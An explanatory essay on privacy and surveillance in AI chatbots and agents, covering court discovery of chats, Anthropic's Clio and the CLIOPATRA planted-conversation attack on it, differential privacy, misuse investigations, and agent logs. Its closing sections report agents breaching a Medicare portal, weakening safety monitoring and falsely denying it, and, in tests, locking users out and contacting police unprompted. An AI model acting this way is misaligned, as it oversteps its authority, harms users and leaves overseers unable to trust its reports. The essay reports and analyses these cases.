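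These figures are useful for showing how often governments request data, but they give little indication of how much OpenAI could hand over. One request may cover several years of a person's chats, and a search for a prompt may involve every user's chats. The counts also exclude private lawsuits, so the 146 does not include the Times order, which produced 20 million conversations.

The counts also exclude chats that police find on a suspect's phone, which they can often get without OpenAI's help. A Washington Post review cited by TechSpot found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

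A better measure would count the accounts and conversations disclosed, the searches across all users, and the chats under legal hold. A company could publish these counts without identifying anyone.

### Rulings on whether AI chats are privileged

Legal privilege lets a person keep certain confidential conversations out of court, such as those with a lawyer or, in most cases, a psychotherapist. Conversations with a chatbot generally have no such protection. In one case TechSpot describes, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In it, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome, but the case shows that people who sue over psychological harm may have to reveal private thoughts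 to the other side.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a former executive accused of fraud had used Claude to prepare material about his defense, which he then shared with his lawyers. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read it. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. The defendant's lawyers also had not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff suggested that the ruling might have been different if they had.

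A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). A woman was representing herself, and her former employer wanted to see how she had used ChatGPT in the case. The judge denied the request under a separate rule that protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. That protection usually survives unless the material reaches an opponent, and the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom the woman had disclosed anything.

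The two rulings are compatible in part, because a confidential conversation with a lawyer can lose its protection if any outsider hears it, while material prepared for a lawsuit does not lose its protection as easily. But Rakoff gave weight to Anthropic's access to the conversation, while the Michigan judge gave little weight to OpenAI's.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats. He said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The argument for this is that people already ask ChatGPT about symptoms, divorces and debts, often because they cannot afford a professional. Without protection, poorer people lack the confidentiality that richer people get from professionals, and their questions can end up in court. Fear of disclosure may also stop people from asking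 for help.

Unlike ChatGPT, a lawyer or therapist has professional training, owes duties to the client and can lose a license for breaching them. OpenAI itself relied on this difference in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, and it would be odd for the company to have a therapist's privilege with none of the duties.

A broad privilege could also hide evidence of serious crimes and of a chatbot's faults. Families who sue OpenAI over a suicide or a shooting need the conversations to show what ChatGPT told the user. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the privilege to the user, who could waive it, and by letting relatives waive it after the user dies. That would not help the victims of a living attacker who refused to waive it.

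Deciding which chats qualify for the privilege would also be hard. Protecting every chat, including requests for recipes, would go too far, but limiting the privilege to medical or legal advice would require someone to sort the conversations first. A privilege would restrict what courts can demand, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI from reading a chat, storing it for years or using it to train a classifier.

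Congress could solve much of the problem without creating a privilege. It could require a warrant for conversations and anything a company infers from them, and let police search for users who entered a particular prompt only when they can show that very few people are likely to match. Judges in civil cases could first order a small sample of conversations, then order more only if the sample proved useful. If companies deleted conversations sooner, there would be less for police, litigants such as newspapers, or thieves to obtain.

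In November 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that the company was developing client-side encryption to make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. The model would still have to process readable text to answer, so the encryption would mainly protect stored conversations. Stuckey also said that automated systems would continue to look for serious dangers and could pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI would therefore still need a way to reveal selected conversations, and a court could try to make the company use it in other cases.

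## Anthropic's Clio and the search for misuse across many conversations

Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, sorts a large sample of conversations into groups by subject, so staff can notice patterns that nobody thought to search for. It doesn't need a suspect or a particular prompt to start from, whereas a warrant for chatbot conversations normally does. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented the system as a way to learn from millions of conversations without having employees read them. Anthropic runs one version for research, which hides who wrote what, and another for safety, which lets some staff trace a group back to individual accounts.

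### How Clio groups conversations

The research version works roughly like this:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
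3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into groups, often thousands of them, by placing each one with the nearest of *k* center points.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. A further check by a model removes descriptions that still contain private information.
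7. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse like a map.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. A person who spent two minutes on each conversation would need more than 3,300 hours. The cost of human readers used to limit how many private conversations a company could examine, and Clio largely removes that limit.

### How accurate and how private the groups are

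To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set, which covered 18 harmful or unethical subjects, the kind of material that safety staff look for. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations.

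Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A summary can therefore make a user look worse than the full conversation would.

For the privacy audit, a model rated text on a scale from 1 (identifies one person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3, for text that might narrow the user down to a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of the 1,237 examples in a separate test.

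The final result is less conclusive than it looks because the audit checked descriptions of groups, and there are far fewer groups than conversations. If each group held about 100 conversations, the audit covered only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

### When safety staff can trace a group to its accounts

The safety version drops two of these protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Anthropic has a good reason, since a protection that hides a patient with a rare illness also hides a small ring of criminals. Anthropic's help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, discloses that the company can link the results of safety runs to individual accounts.

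Tamkin and colleagues describe these conditions:

- Only a small number of authorized staff can see the results.
- When a group looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. They do so in a secure environment.
- Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of the group their conversation landed in.
- Some accounts are exempt, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

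Anthropic writes and enforces all these conditions itself. Tamkin and colleagues describe no judge, regulator or outside panel that has to approve a trace, and no fixed standard for what makes a group suspicious. The safety version is therefore a general surveillance capability in the narrow sense that staff can choose a new subject at any time and find the accounts that discussed it.

Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, then used Clio to group them. Many of the groups were harmless, such as people asking how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Looking for election interference was a reasonable aim, but the first step was to collect sensitive political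 conversations in a form that authorized staff could trace to users' accounts. Clio does not support analysis by location, which is a real restraint on this kind of monitoring.

The safety version has also caught abuse that a classifier reading one conversation at a time would miss. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and removed them.

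Clio can also help protect users from being wrongly flagged. When staff compared Clio's groups of conversations with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers, they found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had also missed some content they should have flagged, such as translations of sexually explicit text.

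### Research on users' work and feelings

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and begun running it for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot with three groups. A Stanford laboratory studied how people divide work with Claude and found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. An Oxford laboratory is studying how people feel while they use Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude saves programmers.

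Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked every group description before sharing it with them. The company left out business customers. For METR's study, it sampled only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic does not mention this condition for the other two studies.

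Anthropic may also combine what people tell it in research interviews with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

This is a new purpose from the user's point of view, since someone who asks Claude for advice about a divorce has not volunteered for a study of emotions. But the new purpose doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep well, because Anthropic described Clio as a research tool from the start and announced the pilot. The public also benefits, since the researchers may publish findings that embarrass the company.

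Research and enforcement are less separate than the two versions of Clio suggest. When a research run produces a group of conversations that appears to break Anthropic's rules, the company's standard practice is to send the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The data doesn't identify anyone, but the team can use it to decide what to look for with tools that can identify users.

Such a tip may also be misleading. Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, however trivial. The instructions for describing groups also slightly favor labels that clearly name harmful behavior. A group with an alarming label may therefore consist mostly of ordinary conversations.

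### An attack on published summaries

Publishing group descriptions could also reveal private facts about individual users. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this risk in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The imagined attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's illness. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and make the group's summary reveal the illness.

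When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack found the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A more cautious version produced an answer in only 17% of cases, but those answers were always right. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack worked for 2% of targets, even when the attacker knew five symptoms.

For the pilot, Anthropic had commissioned its own test from privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic also considered whether an attacker might plant conversations, but judged this far too difficult for the likely reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of theirs, would know a study's design in advance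 and have a motive to try.

For now, Anthropic is probably right that the danger to any particular person is low. The target's conversation would have to be among the 250,000 sampled from a far larger total, and the attacker cannot arrange that. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

A second result is harder to dismiss. Across four families of models, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack extracted an illness. It often passed summaries on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness identify nobody, which is true only if the reader knows nothing else about the person. Anthropic's 2024 audit relied on the same kind of check, so its finding of no leaks is weaker evidence than it seemed.

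OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have similar tools for studying conversations. Annamalai and colleagues think these tools are vulnerable to related attacks but did not test them.

### Differential privacy and the lone offender

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model's judgment. It requires some randomness in the analysis, so that the published result would be almost as likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. Let *M* be the analysis, *x* a set of conversations, and *x*′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible outcome *E*,

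Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

A smaller ε means that one conversation can change the probabilities less, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The same formula shows why this method cannot reliably find a lone offender. Suppose ε is 1, δ is zero, and *E* is an alarm that someone is planning a bombing. If the alarm goes off 1% of the time when no such conversation exists, adding one plotter's conversation can raise that to at most *e* × 1%, or about 2.7%. The system would miss the plotter at least 97% of the time. Better software could not change this, because an alarm that reliably reacted to one conversation would reveal that the conversation was in the data.

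For a network with *n* conversations, however, the factor becomes *e*<sup>*n*ε</sup>. This is already 148 for five conversations, so the limit has little effect on large networks. A differentially private system could therefore reveal that a big spam operation exists, but could not list the accounts behind it.

A team at Google built such a system for chatbot conversations, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It keeps Clio's general approach but adds random noise when choosing each group's center point and counting its conversations. A model then chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts too. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, never the conversations or their summaries.

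The privacy guarantee removes much of the detail. With the loosest settings, the system found about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the topics that a version without the guarantee found. With the strictest, it found about 300 groups and covered 8%. Even the strictest settings had ε values that added up to 5, which is too high to give much protection in the worst case. However, when a language model compared the descriptions, it preferred those produced with the guarantee 62% to 70% of the time.

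Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on this system. With Claude models and a very loose ε of 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against the copy of Clio. Kairouz worked on both papers, so he had some stake in the comparison, but one would expect this result from the mathematics.

Differential privacy suits published research, where losing rare topics is often acceptable, but it removes the information a safety team needs to find one person with a dangerous plan. The research version of Clio has a milder form of the same problem, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

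### How closely investigators read accounts

Companies have investigators who study individual accounts to catch hackers, fraud networks and propaganda operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that gets leads from detection tools, colleagues, partners and public sources, reviews what the user did, and tries to work out who the user is. The team then bans the accounts, improves the classifiers, and may share its findings with governments, partner organizations and the public. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking and produced a summary for each.

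The published cases show how much investigators learn. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers seven kinds of harm over about eight months. In one case, suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organizations, many connected to Ukraine. Their AI agents rebuilt the group's malicious software whenever security products detected it. Anthropic described which mailboxes the group copied, how it spent several days taking apart the design of a drone's vision system, and when a human stepped in to adjust the automated work. The report also prints excerpts from users' prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

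OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is just as detailed. OpenAI identified some users in a Cambodian romance-scam network partly because they had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". The network also had ChatGPT write daily reports that named its victims and estimated how much more money it could take from each. OpenAI removed the names before publishing an excerpt, but its investigators had evidently seen personal details of people who may never have used ChatGPT.

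Reading accounts this closely can also expose surveillance by others. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help editing status reports on a campaign to silence critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, forged documents, and threats against dissidents abroad. Knowing this could help some targets protect themselves better, and they probably would not have learned it from a system that only blocked single messages.

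The reports are better evidence that the companies can find misuse than that they prevent harm. ChatGPT refused to help the same Chinese user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI thinks the romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but most of its evidence comes from what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their figures. In several of Anthropic's cases, the hackers had already stolen the data. One group took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Banning the accounts probably slowed some of these groups, but nobody has measured by how much.

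The companies also chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic states that they are not typical. Successful investigations of spies do not show how often investigators open a security researcher's or novelist's account and find nothing wrong.

Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", a phrase that could cover almost any case and leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes a threshold for reporting violent users to the police. Sharing can help to catch offenders, because OpenAI has found that some of them use several AI models for different parts of one operation. But it can also spread mistakes, as in the Lantern program for child safety.

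### Identity checks for cyber and biology features

Investigators often have to infer who is behind an account. OpenAI concluded that one group of users was probably in mainland China partly because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters and worked during Chinese business hours. An identity check before someone uses a dangerous feature would make some of these inferences unnecessary.

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organizations to submit a government ID before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. That August, it announced a program to give vetted life-science organizations a less restricted version of GPT-5. In February 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models more freely for defensive security work.

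The main argument for these checks is that an attacker and a defender can ask the same question. A security engineer needs to know how malware works, and a vaccine researcher may need to know what makes a virus spread. Anthropic's newest models restrict some biological research that could help make weapons, and such limits can also block legitimate work. If a company knows that a user works for a hospital laboratory, it can answer more of that user's questions and perhaps read fewer of their conversations.

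But a check also attaches a legal name to some of the most sensitive material a company stores. It creates a list of people who work on software vulnerabilities or dangerous pathogens, along with their questions, and a foreign intelligence service would want to steal that list. Independent researchers may also struggle to qualify if the company prefers well-known employers.

Determined attackers can sometimes avoid identity checks. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Identity checks would do more to stop amateurs than to stop a state agency that can forge documents or steal an account.

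A company could reduce the loss of privacy by having a university or employer confirm that a user is qualified, and storing only the resulting permission. It should also store any identity documents separately from the conversations, and use the link between them only for a documented investigation.

### Proposals for mandatory misuse reporting

AI companies currently decide for themselves which hackers or would-be weapon makers to report. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the American research organization Institute for Law and AI, examines two ways of setting the rules by law instead. Both would focus on catastrophic misuse, such as designing a deadly virus or attacking critical infrastructure.

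The first copies the American rule on CSAM, which requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Appeals courts have upheld that rule. A central body could then warn other developers about a banned user who might try their models next. Like any duty limited to what a company knows, this one would give companies a reason to look less carefully. They might also run their models on users' own devices, where they cannot see the conversations.

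California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A narrower law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These include catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model and some thefts of models, so a company does not have to report a user merely for asking suspicious questions.

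The second approach copies the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions and report large ones. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. A similar law for AI would stop companies from avoiding the search for misuse. But it would force them to store material that some now delete, and conversations reveal far more than bank transfers. De Mello Barreto thinks the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Carpenter*, a case on phone location records, could make blanket monitoring of AI users unconstitutional.

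He therefore suggests several possible safeguards:

- Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
- Companies could not send the government conversations in bulk if nothing in them had been flagged.
- They would have to delete the collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could not use the data for any purpose except preventing catastrophic harm, even if it revealed other crimes.
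- Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was expanding, and users could sue over improper access or sharing.

The limit on police use would do the most to prevent function creep but would be the hardest to keep. Sooner or later a scan for biological weapons would turn up evidence of an ordinary murder, and the police would ask for an exception. Legislators could list the exceptions in law, as Singapore did when it limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven serious offenses, but they would have to settle the list before the first case. A duty to report only confirmed attempts at catastrophic misuse would be safer to try first, because it would not require companies to build a larger archive.

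## Monitoring of AI agents that act on a user's accounts and files

An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf, such as browsing, sending email or editing files. It needs a record of what it has read and done, called the agent log, to choose its next step. The agent creates this record even without a legal duty to report misuse, which might force chatbot companies to build larger archives. The log can contain the user's emails, files, screens and purchases, as well as anything other people have sent. Anyone who reads the log to check on the agent therefore also reads about the user and about people who never agreed to use the agent.

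### What an agent log contains

Most agents are language models running in a loop. The model gets a goal, takes one action based on the information it has, checks the result and repeats this until it has finished. Anthropic's developer page *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions that its model Claude can use to operate a desktop computer, including taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. The model issues each action as a separate call, so someone with a full log can reconstruct a session almost click by click. Screenshots are the most revealing entries because they show everything on the screen, whether or not the task requires it.

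Suppose a woman named Ana asks her agent to book a first appointment at a fertility clinic, at a time when her husband can come too. The log might contain these entries:

| Log entry | What it reveals | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | The couple may have trouble conceiving | Ana and her husband |
| An email search for the referral letter | A diagnosis, and a message about a miscarriage that the search also returned | Ana, her doctor and her sister |
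| Both calendars | Work meetings, and a job interview her husband has not told his employer about | Ana, her husband and their colleagues |
| A screenshot of the booking page | Which doctor is free, and a chat notification that appeared at that moment | The clinic's doctor and a friend |
| The clinic's form | Date of birth, address, insurance number and medication | Ana |
| The deposit | Card details, price and time | Ana |
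| An email to her manager | When she will be away, and the reason she gave | Ana and her manager |
| A note saved for future tasks | The couple want a child | Ana and her husband |

If Ana had asked an ordinary chatbot how to choose a clinic, it would have stored only what she typed and its answers. Her agent has collected private facts about several other people in response to a one-sentence request.

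Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, makes the same point in an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips (2026), *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. An agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, even if they never agreed to it. Avoiding agents oneself therefore gives little protection. If a share *p* of people let an agent read their messages, someone who writes to *n* people has at least one such correspondent with probability

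1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

assuming that people choose independently. With *p* at only 5%, that is 40% for someone with 10 correspondents and 79% for someone with 30.

Three parties can use what an agent reads to watch people: the AI company, an employer that deploys the agent, and the agent itself, which may act on what it finds.

### How Anthropic reviews computer use

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Classifiers that judge one interaction at a time are poorly suited to monitoring this. A request to click a button may come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers, and only the pattern shows which. In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution:

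1. A model condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of pages of text and images, into a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses Claude.
3. The report includes a harm rating and points to the interactions that best support it.
4. An employee reads the worrying reports. If the employee agrees that the user may have broken the rules, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
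5. If the review confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

Clio gives a broad view across many users, while this method examines one person in depth.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Those are good results, but a report on a heavy user may draw on 200 summaries, and at that rate about eight would not be accurate enough, so reading the originals is an important safeguard. The random sample also helps, because the cited interactions are chosen to be the most incriminating ones. However, it requires an employee to read sessions in which nothing looked wrong.

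The method can also find harms nobody thought to list. Anthropic instructs the model to flag anything overtly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not mention. This flexibility helps safety, but it also brings the system close to a tool for general surveillance. Anthropic can produce a readable account of everything a person has used the agent for, and could change the instructions to make the account emphasize something else. The restraints are internal rules. Only Anthropic's Safeguards team uses the method, and the summaries have the same access controls as the original text.

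In early 2025 the benefit of monitoring was still modest. The worst behavior Sumers and colleagues had seen from anyone other than known testers was a little advertising spam on online marketplaces.

According to AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*, OpenAI could keep deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, its early web-browsing agent, for up to 90 days, compared with 30 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and said it needed the time to combat misuse. ChatGPT's later agent mode had the same 90-day limit, according to Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs*. A new kind of product does need more checking at first, but these limits let OpenAI keep agent records, which reveal more than ordinary chats, for three times as long.

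### What Meta and OpenAI disclose about personal agents

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email and messages. It had about 4 million users by early October, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which examined the agent's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates written profiles of the user and of people the user has mentioned or corresponded with, including people who don't use Muse. The profiles record how these people met, what they have argued about, and the alliances and tensions among them. The instructions also tell the agent to infer goals the user has never stated and to note which reminders work best on the user.

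Meta did not dispute these findings. It told TIME that Muse remembers such things to be useful, and that users decide how much access it gets. That is a fair description of the purpose, since an assistant that knows who Ana's sister is will make fewer mistakes. But like ChatGPT's memories, Muse's profiles condense private messages into notes that Meta's staff, the police or a court could later want for another purpose, even though the profiles are not safety monitoring.

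Meta has set some limits. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer in Meta's cloud, and Meta says that neither its advertising system nor other people's agents receive the data. Users can open the agent's files and session logs, which is how TIME could read the instructions. But agents send Meta general lessons from their work, after removing names and other identifying details. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that, by default, Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its models, though they can turn this off. Meta has promised a mode in which even the company cannot see the data, but it was not yet available when TIME and Fried published.

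Deleting what an agent has learned is difficult. A user can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message may remain in the chat, and its instructions tell the agent not to mention this. Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, have a similar problem. A user can stop a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this does not automatically delete what the dot has already received, according to Grantham-Philips.

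A dot can see a great deal of a person's life. It has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (OpenAI's *dots のご紹介*, 2026, the Japanese version of the launch announcement). It also starts with what ChatGPT has remembered about the user (OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*). When OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, its examples included a dot noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a price cut on a television the user had bought weeks earlier (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A dot can notice such changes only if it keeps checking bills and purchases without being asked.

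In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI promises that users can follow a dot's work and that a separate check happens before it acts. Unlike a later review of the log, such a check can stop a mistake before it does harm. OpenAI says that, for its consumer services in general, a limited number of authorized employees can access content, and that it may send selected portions to outside contractors for safety work and data labeling.

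Users do not always understand how much access they have given. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and said Robb was home when he wasn't. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he set up the connection, but had expected the agent to ask before sharing his address. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without being given access. Meta replied that users have to turn on two settings to allow this. Such a dispute would be hard to settle without a log that the user can read. In October, Apple announced new controls on what agents can access on a Mac.

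### The Medicare breach and other incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that emails and text messages later showed delays and worries inside the Australian government too.

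By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. On October 20 OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to ABC News, one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents are the best argument for watching agents closely. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent can break into a computer while its user is asleep. The false denial matters especially because nobody can rely on an agent's own account of what it did, so the company needs an independent record that the agent cannot change.

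But the incidents support monitoring what agents do more strongly than monitoring what they read. A company could detect a break-in from a log of which outside computers an agent contacted, which passwords it used and which files it copied, without recording the user's private letters. What the agent read matters more when investigators want to know why it acted, for example whether its user had asked for the break-in. A company could therefore examine actions routinely and look at what the agent read only when an action seems dangerous.

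Albanese complained that OpenAI took months to tell the government, and more logging would not have solved that problem either. A deadline for notifying the owner of a breached system would have helped more, without requiring the company to collect anything else about its users.

### What employers can export

Employers often have more direct access to AI records than the police do. In the business version of ChatGPT, employers can export time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and memories, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. Administrators may view logs of employees' activity, and may access, share and remove what they write, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service.

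The export system works with software that looks for leaked data, detects security threats or gathers evidence for lawsuits. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* also says that exports include chats an employee has locked with a PIN, so the PIN keeps out a colleague who borrows the laptop but not the employer. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises employers who want them for longer to download them continuously, so the limit does little to protect an employee whose company keeps everything. OpenAI also records every request to the system, a useful restraint that gives investigators a way to find an administrator who has been snooping.

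Agents that organizations build in ChatGPT are subject to the same controls. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes logs and metadata about these agents that employers can use for audits and as legal evidence. From November 18, 2026, eligible business and university workspaces also had access to Dots unless an administrator opted out. If Ana booked her appointment through an agent at work, her employer might be able to learn that she was trying to have a child.

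Employers have good reasons to keep records. A bank has to know whether an agent sent customers' account numbers to the wrong company, and a hospital has to know who opened a patient's file. An employer may also be liable for what its agent does. But a manager could use the same records to find out who is looking for another job or talking to a union.

Laws on this kind of monitoring vary widely. Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers to tell new employees in writing that they may monitor email, telephone and internet use. The rule prevents secret monitoring but does not limit how much an employer reads. Someone who signed such a notice in 2022 may not realize that it now covers an agent with access to their calendar.

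European law requires more of employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had recorded an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on a work messaging account, then dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts had not adequately protected it. Courts must consider whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring beforehand, how far it went, what justified it, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, also has a right to take part in the decision before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behavior or performance.

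According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms make the employer responsible for obtaining any necessary consent. Under the GDPR, an employee's consent is often invalid because few people feel free to refuse their employer. An employee also cannot consent on behalf of someone else, such as a sister whose message the agent reads.

### Agents that report their users

An agent with access to email can also report its users if it comes across something that looks like a crime. Anthropic described this in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on testing and safety published with the model in May 2025. Testers put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer, and told it to act boldly or take initiative. It frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. In one example, it wrote to the US drug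 regulator about a fictional company that planned to falsify a clinical trial.

Anthropic wrote that reporting a user might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful about telling agents to act boldly in ethically doubtful situations. The scenarios were artificial, so they do not show how often agents report real users.

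Other tests show that an agent can badly misjudge what it sees. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. One model believed it had closed the business, saw that it was still being charged $2 a day, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Anthropic tested several companies' models with Petri, an automated testing tool it released in October 2025, and found that the models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in candy.

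Small changes in the set-up also affect whether an agent reports wrongdoing. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that models did so more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A user would therefore find it hard to predict whether an agent might report them.

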